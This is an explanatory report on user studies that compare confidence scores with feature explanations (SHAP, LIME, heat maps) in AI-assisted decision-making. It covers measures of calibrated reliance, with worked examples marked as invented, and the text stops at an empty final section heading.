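# Experiments comparing confidence scores with explanations of AI predictions

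## Confidence scores, explanations and how a comparison is scored

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Organisations prefer this to full automation when errors are costly, as in medical diagnosis, law enforcement and financial investment, because no model is always right and a person remains responsible for the outcome. The person improves on the model only by accepting its good recommendations and overruling its bad ones, which are hard to tell apart without more information. Some interfaces therefore show a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct, while others explain why the model made the prediction. Researchers have run user studies comparing these displays since the 2010s.

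Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked participants to judge from short profiles whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile describes a 50-year-old married man who works 40 hours a week in an executive or managerial job in the private sector. A model trained on data from the same census also made a prediction. The participant then chose which answer to submit, gaining five cents if it was correct and losing two if it was wrong.

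### The two displays

For the man in the profile, the confidence score might be 70%. Zhang and colleagues expressed the score as a frequency, telling participants that the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", because people tend to understand frequencies better than probabilities. Unlike the score, which applies to one case, a model's overall accuracy is a single figure for all cases, so it may make users more or less willing to follow the AI in general but cannot help them tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones. In a task with two possible answers, the score runs from 50%, where the model rates both answers as equally likely, to 100%, because the model picks the answer it rates as more likely.

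A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. Researchers call scores calibrated when about 80% of the predictions shown at 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their models before showing the scores to anyone. Some kinds of model are not calibrated until their developers apply a statistical correction. If a model gives scores of 90% to predictions that are right 60% of the time, a user who believes those scores will make errors that a recommendation without a score might not have caused.

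An explanation is information about why the model made a particular prediction. A feature explanation, produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME, shows how much each input pushed the prediction in either direction. In the income task this was a bar chart with one bar per attribute, orange for attributes that pushed towards an income above $50,000 and blue for those that pushed below, plus a bar for the starting chance of a person with average values. For a picture, a heat map can mark the influential regions. Other explanations point to similar cases. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a nutrition task in which a verdict on a meal's fat content was supported either by photographs of four plates that the simulated AI classed as similar or by a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Explanations can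 also be written reasons, which Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, took from a large language model (LLM) or a human expert. Checkable evidence, such as the passage that contains the answer, is an explanation that the user can test against the question without understanding the model.

A calibrated confidence score gives the AI's chance of being right, so users with some idea of their own chance should follow the AI when its chance is higher and trust themselves when it is lower. The weak point is the user's estimate of their own chance. In a two-choice task, the score never falls below 50%, so it is never a reason to pick the other answer. It can raise accuracy only if people do better than the AI on some of the cases where its score is low.

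Researchers hoped that explanations, unlike confidence scores, would expose bad reasoning. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is an image classifier whose classifications of huskies depended on snow. A user who sees the snow highlighted knows not to trust the classification, however high the confidence score. Explanations might also reveal uncertainty, because no single attribute may stand out in an uncertain case, which makes the user wary. Users can work out which way the model leans by subtracting the total of the blue bars from the total of the orange bars, with a result near zero meaning a toss-up, but they have to do this calculation themselves. A sensible reason can also accompany a wrong prediction. Marriage and a managerial job are good grounds for predicting a high income, but some married managers earn $45,000.

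### The four arms of a full comparison

An arm is one version of the display in an experiment. A full comparison has four arms: the prediction only, the prediction with a confidence score, the prediction with an explanation, and a combined arm with both. Researchers compare these arms in pairs to answer different questions.

| Arms compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Prediction only and confidence only | Does a score improve on a bare recommendation? |
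| Prediction only and explanation only | Does an explanation improve on a bare recommendation? |
| Confidence only and explanation only | Which display is better alone? |
| Confidence only and combined | Does an explanation add anything once users have the score? |
| Explanation only and combined | Does a score add anything once users have the explanation? |
| Prediction only and combined | Does the whole package help, whichever part is responsible? |

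For a designer who can already show a calibrated score, the most important comparison is between the confidence-only condition and the combined condition, which adds an explanation to the score. A study can easily leave this comparison out. Suppose adding an explanation to a bare prediction raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, but adding it to a prediction with a score leaves accuracy at 75%. This could happen if the explanation helped only by hinting at uncertainty that the score already shows. An experiment without the combined condition would find the four-point gain but miss that the explanation adds nothing when the score is present.

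Cohen and colleagues tested people on visual reasoning puzzles. Separate groups saw the AI's prediction alone, or with an LLM's written reasons, a heat map, or the model's probabilities. No group saw reasons and probabilities together. The groups also differed in more than the display, because the written reasons came with predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM, while the heat maps and probabilities came with predictions from DCNet, a separate puzzle-solving model. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group, which equalises the number of errors but does not make them equally easy to spot.

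It also helps to know how accurate people are without the AI and how accurate the AI is alone. A team that is more accurate than both has reached complementary performance. In Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with only a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The AI alone was right on 75% of the questions, so the explanations improved people's accuracy but did not make the team better than the AI.

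### What the studies count

Reliance means following the AI's recommendation in the final decision. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call trust calibration, means following the AI more when it is more likely to be right. The usual measures of calibrated reliance can disagree, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical two-choice task with 100 cases, the AI is right on 75. With display X, people accept 68 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. With display Y, they accept 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Because there are only two choices, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so X leads to 68 + 5 = 73 correct decisions and Y to 60 + 15 = 75. People also answer every case alone before they see the AI's answer. Their initial answers match the AI's on 60 cases, and they keep all of those answers.

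| Measure | Definition | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement percentage | Final decisions that match the AI, out of all cases | 88% | 70% |
| Switch percentage | Changes to the AI's answer, out of cases where the person first disagreed | 70% | 25% |
| Overreliance | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of all wrong ones | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance | Right recommendations rejected, out of all right ones | 9% | 20% |
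| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions, out of all cases | 73% | 75% |

Agreement is higher under X but accuracy is higher under Y, so a researcher who judged the displays by agreement would pick the one that led to more mistakes. In a two-choice task, final accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy, plus the wrong recommendations that people overrule, minus the right ones that they overrule. That gives 75 + 5 − 7 = 73 for X and 75 + 15 − 15 = 75 for Y. Accepting every recommendation would also give 75, so neither display improves on that.

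People who agree with an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. In the invented example, 70% agreement under display Y allows anywhere from 45 to 95 correct decisions. This is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person tells its good advice from its bad. Someone who accepted 88 recommendations at random, as many as people accepted under X, would get 69 cases right. Someone who accepted 70 at random, as many as under Y, would get 60. People under X beat random acceptance by four cases and people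 under Y beat it by fifteen. People under Y were therefore much better at judging the AI's advice, but they lost most of that advantage by overruling it too often.

Researchers use the switch percentage because agreement also counts cases where the person's first answer already matched the AI's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the final decision in such cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI. In the example, those 60 cases count toward both agreement figures, so the displays differ by 18 points on agreement but by 45 on switching. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat switching as the stricter test. It still counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one, so some studies split the disagreements by whether the person or the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for relative AI reliance and relative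 self-reliance. The first is the share of cases on which people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. The second is the share on which they kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If 52 of the 60 shared answers were correct, people under X switched on 16 of the 23 cases where the AI was right and kept their answer on 5 of the 17 where they were right. Under Y, they switched on 8 of the 23 and kept their answer on 15 of the 17.

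All of these switching measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure. The procedure may change behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to give a preliminary answer first. Switch percentages may therefore overstate how well an interface works if it normally shows the AI's answer from the start.

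Overreliance can also be calculated with different denominators. From here on, this report uses overreliance and underreliance as defined in the table above. Raees and Papangelis instead define overreliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Their formula gives overreliance of 30% for X and 5% for Y, compared with 80% and 40% under the table's definition, for the same decisions. They also found that 13 of the 22 studies reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. This imbalance favours displays that merely make people more suspicious of the AI. A study that measured only overreliance would show that Y halved it, but not that Y more than doubled the number of good recommendations people rejected.

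When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes on which the participant chose the correct answer.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust the AI, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, is easier than any of this. But a single rating of the whole system doesn't measure calibrated reliance, which depends on treating different cases differently. For example, two people can both rate their trust in the AI 4 out of 5 when one always follows it and the other follows it only when it is right.

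Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly that choosing an explanation by questionnaire can leave more of the AI's errors uncorrected. Its 65 participants saw ingredient lists in one half of the session and similar plates in the other. They trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and most said they preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar plates. Trust also varied with the task. A separate group, who only had to guess what the AI would decide, trusted it more with the similar plates.

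People's confidence in their own answers is misleading in a similar way. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their self-rated confidence at the same stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. Accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer, and adding the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

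In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between ratings of trust in the AI and agreement with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But within each of the three groups, which saw different displays, the correlation was negative, and significantly so in two. The overall correlation may be due more to differences between the groups than to trusting people being more likely to follow the AI.

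Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a different setting, in which an LLM argued for an answer in conversation. In one experiment, ratings broadly matched behaviour. Participants rated LLM advisors as more reliable than human ones and also followed them more. In another experiment, participants who never learned the correct answers rated consistently wrong and consistently right assistants differently for deceptiveness, but on the last question they adopted the wrong assistant's answer 48% of the time and the right assistant's 38%, a difference well within chance.

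## First comparisons, 2015–2019

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and argued that explanations can warn users of wrong predictions. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction. Sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare these reasons with what she knows about flu and reject the prediction if they are bad. This works only if she can recognise a bad reason and if wrong predictions come with bad reasons.

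### The case for explaining single predictions

LIME can explain any model because it uses only the model's outputs. To explain a prediction about a text, it makes thousands of copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. Here $f$ is the original model, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the copies, $\pi_x$ weights each copy by its closeness to the original text $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises a $g$ that is too complicated to read. The explanation is therefore an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against assuming that it is trustworthy.

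The best argument for explanations in the LIME paper concerns a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a separate set of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of these words. It was less accurate on the original messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that generalized worse. Crowd workers with no machine learning background were good at picking the better version when they saw explanations from both side by side. A confidence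 score would probably not have helped them, because developers usually check calibration on the same kind of data as accuracy, and on that data "Posting" did predict atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

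This result is good evidence that explanations can expose a broken model to people who know what one looks like. It is much weaker evidence about single predictions, because the students judged the classifier as a whole and never had to accept or reject its answer on a particular photograph. No group saw confidence scores. Some of the change may also have come from seeing the ten photographs a second time, since no group did so without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues did test trust in single predictions, but with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users could identify all of them. LIME beat the other explanation methods in this test, but real users might not be able to identify the untrustworthy features.

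In one of the paper's examples, an image model labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation increases trust even if the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the model is behaving reasonably. That may be a fair reason to trust the model in general, but not to accept this answer. The model gave "electric guitar" a probability of only 0.32, against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", so the score would have been a better warning of the error than the explanation.

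### Early studies that showed both kinds of information

In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched seven clinicians use a mock-up of diagnostic software for balance disorders. None of the clinicians specialised in these disorders. They entered the details of up to eight fictional patients and accepted or rejected the software's diagnosis for each. Half of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Each diagnosis came with a percentage of certainty and a list of the patient facts behind it. One patient was a 22-year-old student who drank 65 units of alcohol a week and had recently had falls, tinnitus and vomiting. The software wrongly diagnosed a vestibular schwannoma (a benign tumour on the balance nerve) with 81% certainty.

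The percentages had little effect on whether the clinicians accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses shown with a high percentage (above 75%) and 18 of the 26 shown with a low one (below 30%). But the researchers had assigned the percentages at random, and two of the four high ones and two of the four low ones belonged to wrong diagnoses. The percentages contained no information about whether a diagnosis was correct, so ignoring them did no harm. Four of the seven clinicians also made comments showing that they did not understand what the percentage meant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how clinicians would use calibrated scores.

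Four clinicians saw a full list of facts, with medical history, symptoms and examination results, and three saw only the examination results.

| | Full list | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

The full list seems to have made the clinicians more willing to accept the diagnosis, right or wrong, and their decisions did not improve. One clinician who saw it said, "I guess this thing knows more than me", and accepted the diagnosis. Those who saw the short list complained that the software was ignoring the patient's history, and they rejected more of its correct diagnoses. But the study had only seven participants, and Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests. Three of the seven accepted every diagnosis they saw, so replacing one person could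 change the results. Because everyone saw both a percentage and a list, the results cannot be used to compare either display with a diagnosis alone, or the two displays with each other.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did show confidence scores and explanations to separate groups. Participants and a simulated robot searched a town of eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen. The robot gave either its assessment alone, its assessment and a confidence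 score ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or its assessment and an account of what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. When the camera failed, its readings could conflict with those of the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence. These scores, unlike the percentages in the clinical study, could therefore warn participants that an assessment might be wrong.

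With the perfect robot, the display made no significant difference. With the faulty one it made a large difference:

| Display (faulty robot) | Assessments followed | Correct decisions | Right assessments followed (estimate) | Wrong assessments followed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78% | 57% |
| With confidence score | 84.6% | 91.9% | 96% | 28% |
| With sensor observations | 81.5% | 87.0% | 91% | 34% |

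Wang and colleagues report the first two columns of figures. The estimates come from these figures and the robot's reported error rate of 16.7%. People make a correct decision either by following a right assessment or by overruling a wrong one. The share followed and the share correct therefore give two equations, which can be solved for how often people followed right assessments and how often they followed wrong ones. The estimates are rough because a team that had to start again encountered more buildings, and perhaps a different share of errors.

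Even so, both displays seem to have produced calibrated reliance, with people following more of the good advice and less of the bad. Both groups did better than the 83.3% they would have reached by always following the robot, and both made statistically significant gains in correct decisions over the assessment alone. The five-point difference between the confidence score and the observations was not statistically significant, but with 19 and 18 people in those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. No group saw both displays, so the experiment cannot show whether either adds anything to the other.

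The conditions were also unusually favorable to explanations. A single sensor caused all of the errors, and participants learned after each building whether the robot had been right, so those who read the observations could work out that the camera was the problem. Few real models have errors that are so easy to trace. Wang and colleagues note that someone who sees only a confidence score may decide just as well but will never learn that the camera needs repair. People who saw the score still rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, against 3.66 for those who saw only the assessment, although a percentage does not show how the robot decides.

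In *What can AI do for me?* (2018), Feng and Boyd-Graber had trivia experts and novices play Quizbowl, a game in which players can answer before they have heard the whole question. The players had a computer teammate that presented its prediction in three ways: guesses with scores, highlighted words, and supporting evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber proposed judging each by how much it improved the players' performance. But the scores appeared only with the guesses, so the experiment can't show how much the scores themselves helped. In 2019 Weerts and colleagues tested explanations on a different task, processing alerts.

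### When the AI is far better than its users

Explanations also raised accuracy in an experiment on hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to decide whether a review was genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had written the deceptive ones for an earlier study. A simple word-based model was right on 87% of the reviews, while people working alone were right on 51.1%, no better than chance.

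Lai and Tan tested nine displays, with 80 people per display and 20 reviews per person. Three of them showed an explanation without the model's answer. These were highlighted words, words shaded by importance (a heat map), and a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. The highlights and the heat map helped slightly and the similar reviews did not help significantly. Some people apparently learned a rule from the highlights, such as one who noticed that deceptive reviews in the training examples used "my" and "I" a lot. Accuracy rose much further once people saw the model's answer:

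| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help from the model | 51.1% |
| Answer only | 61.9% |
| Answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Answer and heat map | 72.5% |
| Answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing a heat map with the model's answer raised people's accuracy by almost eleven points over showing the answer alone, but it also led them to accept more of the model's wrong answers. People with the heat map accepted 78.7% of the model's answers. By the calculation used for the robot, they accepted about 79% of the right answers and about 74% of the wrong ones. People who saw only the answer were 61.9% accurate, and Lai and Tan report that they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so they accepted at most about 66% of either kind. The heat map therefore raised acceptance of right answers by at least 13 points and of wrong answers by at least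 8.

Accepting more answers was enough to produce nearly all of the gain. If someone accepts a random share $p$ of the answers in a two-choice task, and the AI is right 87% of the time, their accuracy is $0.87p + 0.13(1 - p)$, or $0.13 + 0.74p$. Each ten-point increase in the acceptance rate therefore adds 7.4 points of accuracy. At the heat map group's acceptance rate the formula gives 71.2%, and the group reached 72.5%, so their judgement about which answers to accept added about one point. Accepting every answer would have given them 87%.

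When the AI in an experiment is far more accurate than its users, a display can raise their accuracy without helping them tell which predictions are wrong. If people are right 51% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with the AI on about 49 of every 100 reviews. The AI will be right on about 42 of those and the person on about 7, so a display that persuades people to follow the AI on every disagreement will greatly raise their accuracy. If the person and the AI were each right 75% of the time, they would disagree on about 38 reviews, and each would be right on half of them. Always following the AI would then gain nothing, and a display could raise accuracy only by helping people tell good advice from bad.

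Other results in the same study suggest that much of the displays' effect was persuasion. Lai and Tan also tried a heat map that highlighted words at random. It contained no information about the model, but it raised acceptance to 73.4%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. The real heat map raised acceptance a further 5.3 points, so people did get something from it, or at least found it more convincing. False statements of the model's accuracy also raised acceptance. People who read that the model was right about 50% of the time, which would make it useless, still followed it significantly more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant "5 out of 10 times", the kind of wording that Zhang and colleagues later chose for their scores.

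Lai and Tan acknowledged that machines far outperform people at their task, and questioned how far the results would carry over to bail decisions or medical diagnosis. They preferred showing a heat map to announcing the model's accuracy because it gave similar results with a weaker push and left people more in control. That control is hard to reconcile with the finding that people shown the heat map accepted three quarters of the model's wrong answers.

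The study also cannot show how explanations compare with confidence scores, because no group saw a score for each prediction, alone or with a heat map. Its 87% figure was an overall accuracy. The income experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, in part as a reply to Lai and Tan, included both confidence scores and explanations.

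## 2020: confidence scores against feature explanations

In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, the AI was so much more accurate than people that anything leading them to follow it more often raised their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose a task with a smaller gap. On the census profiles, people working alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI about 75% of the time. Always following the AI was still better than never following it, but a person who could spot enough of its errors would do better still.

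### The confidence score

Seventy-two people took part in the first experiment, nine in each of eight groups. The groups differed in whether people saw a confidence score, whether they saw the AI's prediction, and whether the AI had all the information that they had. People who could not see the prediction could still choose to submit it as their answer. After some training trials, each participant judged 40 profiles, giving their own answer before deciding whether to switch to the AI's. The pay gave them a small incentive to do well, since 40 decisions earned an average of $1.30 at the AI's accuracy and $1.02 at 65% accuracy.

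Zhang and colleagues spread the 40 profiles evenly over five confidence levels, so each person saw eight profiles per level. The midpoints of five equal bands between 50% and 100% average 75%, so a calibrated model should be right on about 75% of such a set. The even spread also included many low-confidence cases, where a confidence score is most useful, but users might see far fewer of these in practice.

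People who saw the confidence score switched to the AI's answer more often as confidence rose, while people who did not see it switched about as often when the AI was unsure as when it was nearly certain. This difference was clear (interaction F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001), and the F value corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.20, a large effect by the usual conventions. The test used all eight groups, so it compares 36 people who saw the score with 36 who did not, and it is the most solid result in the paper.

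People followed the AI more when doing so was warranted, but their final accuracy did not change.

Zhang and colleagues attributed this to overlap between the AI's errors and people's. The profiles on which the AI had low confidence also tended to be hard for people, who were working from much the same census attributes. So when a low confidence score led people to doubt the AI's answer, they often had no better answer of their own.

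The confidence score could have made decisions only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose people had been right on 65% of the profiles at every confidence level. The score would have given them a reason to prefer their own answer only at the lowest level, where the AI was right about 55% of the time. That level covered a fifth of the cases, so a gain of ten points there would have raised overall accuracy from the AI's 75% to 77% under the best policy based on the score alone. The gain would be smaller if people do worse on the low-confidence cases than on the others, as Zhang and colleagues found.

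The next table illustrates the same point about switching. The AI's accuracy at each level is the midpoint of the band. The figures for people are invented, but they average 65% and fall as the AI's confidence falls. The last two columns assume that the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated within each band.

| AI's confidence | AI right | Person right (invented) | Only the AI right | Only the person right |
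|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 53% | 26% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 58% | 27% | 20% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 26% | 16% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 71% | 25% | 11% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 78% | 21% | 4% |

If people switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements at every confidence level, their final accuracy is 69%. If they switch in 20% of disagreements at the lowest level, rising in steps of ten points to 60% at the highest, it is 69.7%. A steeper rise, from 0% to 80%, gives only 70.5%. Switching every time gives 75%, because the AI is more likely to be right at every level. In a task like this, people's reliance can become much better calibrated while their accuracy changes by only about a point.

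The experiment could not have reliably detected a change that small. Over 40 two-choice decisions, chance alone makes a person's accuracy vary by about seven points either way. With 36 people in each group, the true difference would have to be nearly five points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The accuracy result therefore rules out a large benefit from the score, but not the small one that the task allowed.

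A person could still beat the policies in the table by knowing which of their own answers were good. People do act on their confidence, as in the visual-puzzle experiment of Cohen and colleagues, where each extra point of self-rated confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.48, within individuals, between people's confidence and their accuracy.

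*Who Should I Trust* (2023) used the income task again, this time estimating each person's own chance of being right, which Zhang and colleagues' participants had to guess. Its method bases the estimate on how the person handled similar training cases, and the result can be compared with the AI's calibrated confidence. The study was also designed so that people and the AI would be about equally accurate alone, because a team has more room to outperform both when neither is much better than the other.

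### The bar chart

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine new people and showed them the AI's prediction with a SHAP bar chart but no confidence score. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had seen the prediction with a confidence score.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and score | Prediction and SHAP bars |
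|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Recruited for | First experiment | First experiment | Second experiment |
| Switching as the AI's confidence rose | Flat | Rose | Flat |

People shown the explanation bars switched less often than people shown the confidence score (p < .001), and how often they switched varied as little across confidence levels as it did for people shown only the prediction. Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = .457).

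This is a stranger result than it looks, because anyone who adds up the bars can recover the score.

### Recovering the score from the bars

SHAP comes with a guarantee that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call local accuracy. The contributions of all the attributes, added to a base value, equal the model's output for that case:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

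Here $f(x)$ is the output for person $x$, $M$ is the number of attributes, $\phi_i$ is the contribution of attribute $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's expected output given no information about the person.

SHAP's contributions add up because it starts from the base value, reveals the attributes one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The changes therefore sum to the distance between the base value and the final output. Because the size of each change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose the base value is −1.15, knowing only that a man is married moves it to 0.05, knowing only that he is a manager moves it to −0.45, and knowing both moves it to 1.05. Revealing marriage first gives marriage a contribution of 1.20 and the job 1.00. Revealing the job first gives the job 0.70 and marriage 1.50. The averages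 are 1.35 for marriage and 0.85 for the job, which sum to 2.20, the distance from −1.15 to 1.05. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of contributions satisfies local accuracy and two other reasonable conditions, including that an attribute's contribution should not fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

Those numbers are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a high income to the probability of a low one. According to the SHAP library's documentation, this is the default scale for several popular tree-based models. A sum of zero means a 50% probability of a high income, which is the decision boundary, and the model's confidence increases as the sum moves away from zero in either direction. A sum $s$ converts to a probability by $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

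Here are two invented men, both of whom the model predicts to earn more than $50,000:

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Married | +1.30 | +1.30 |
| Occupation | +0.90 (manager) | +0.30 (sales) |
| Education | +0.75 (bachelor's degree) | −0.25 (some college) |
| Age | +0.60 (50) | −0.20 (31) |
| Hours per week | −0.05 (40) | +0.35 (50) |
| Private sector | −0.15 | −0.15 |
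| Sum | +2.20 | +0.20 |
| Probability of a high income | 90% | 55% |

The model is confident in its prediction for the first man but gives the second only a 55% chance of a high income. The second man's attributes contribute 1.95 in favour of a high income and 0.60 against. His prediction is still close to even because most people in the invented population earn less than $50,000, so the calculation starts from a base value well below zero. A user who overlooked the base value would get a sum of 1.35, which corresponds to 79%.

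The chart would be easier to add up on the probability scale, where the second man's bars would run from a base of 24% to 55%. The SHAP library offers this scale for some models, but using it can change which attribute looks most important. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* points out that moving a prediction from 98% to 99.99% takes far more evidence than moving it from 50% to 60%. In log-odds, the first move is 5.3 and the second is 0.4. On the probability scale the first move is smaller, so an attribute that supplies a lot of evidence near certainty gets a short bar.

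Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both, so the values in a LIME chart may add up to only a rough estimate of the model's confidence.

With SHAP and a calibrated model, the group shown bars had at least as much information about the AI's reliability as the group shown scores, but the bars did not make that information easy to see.

### Why people did not add them up

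Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people looking at individual bars and missing the balance between them. A prediction near the decision boundary can still have one or two long bars, and a long bar looks like a good reason. In the invented example, marriage is the longest bar for both men and is the same length in each chart, so someone who checks whether the top reason is sensible will be equally satisfied with both predictions.

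The sum is also hard to judge by eye. A confidence of 60% corresponds to 0.41 in log-odds, and 70% to 0.85. To tell them apart on the second man's chart, a user would have to notice a difference of 0.44 in the net total of seven bars whose combined length is 3.70, and make the same kind of judgment for the next 39 profiles.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while using explanations. Half judged incomes from newer census data, and the other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies. Each person answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction, eight of them with LIME weights. Chen and colleagues labelled a quarter of all the cases "Low Diff", those with LIME explanations in which the weights for and against came closest to cancelling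 out.

Their counts for the income task show that the AI was less reliable when the feature weights nearly cancelled. It was right on 13 of the 33 Low Diff decisions, where this happened, and on 52 of the other 71. Both shares are lower than they would be in ordinary use because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong predictions. But people followed the AI on 29 of the 33 Low Diff decisions (88%) and on 59 of the other 71 (83%). There were too few decisions to make the five-point difference meaningful, but the counts show no sign that people were more cautious when the weights nearly cancelled, as they should have been.

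The recordings fit this. Chen and colleagues found only two cases across both tasks in which the AI was wrong, the person had been right alone, and the person noticed that the weights were balanced. In eight cases in the income task, the person gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In five of these, the person admitted having little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, the person agreed with the explanation but had looked at only some of the attributes, a habit that Zhang and colleagues had suspected.

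These participants were better placed than most to read such charts. Nearly three quarters had often used machine learning tools or called themselves experts, and thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention. Their accuracy on the income task was 60.6% with the LIME explanations and 61.1% without any help. When Chen and colleagues asked how to improve the system, some participants suggested adding a confidence or uncertainty figure for each prediction.

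The same study also records the opposite error. One participant had the right answer, and the AI agreed, but the participant saw that factors pushed in both directions and switched to the wrong answer. A balance near zero means only that the model is unsure, and predictions near the boundary are often right. Even someone who reads the bars correctly can wrongly treat the model's uncertainty as evidence for the other answer.

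### How far the comparison reaches

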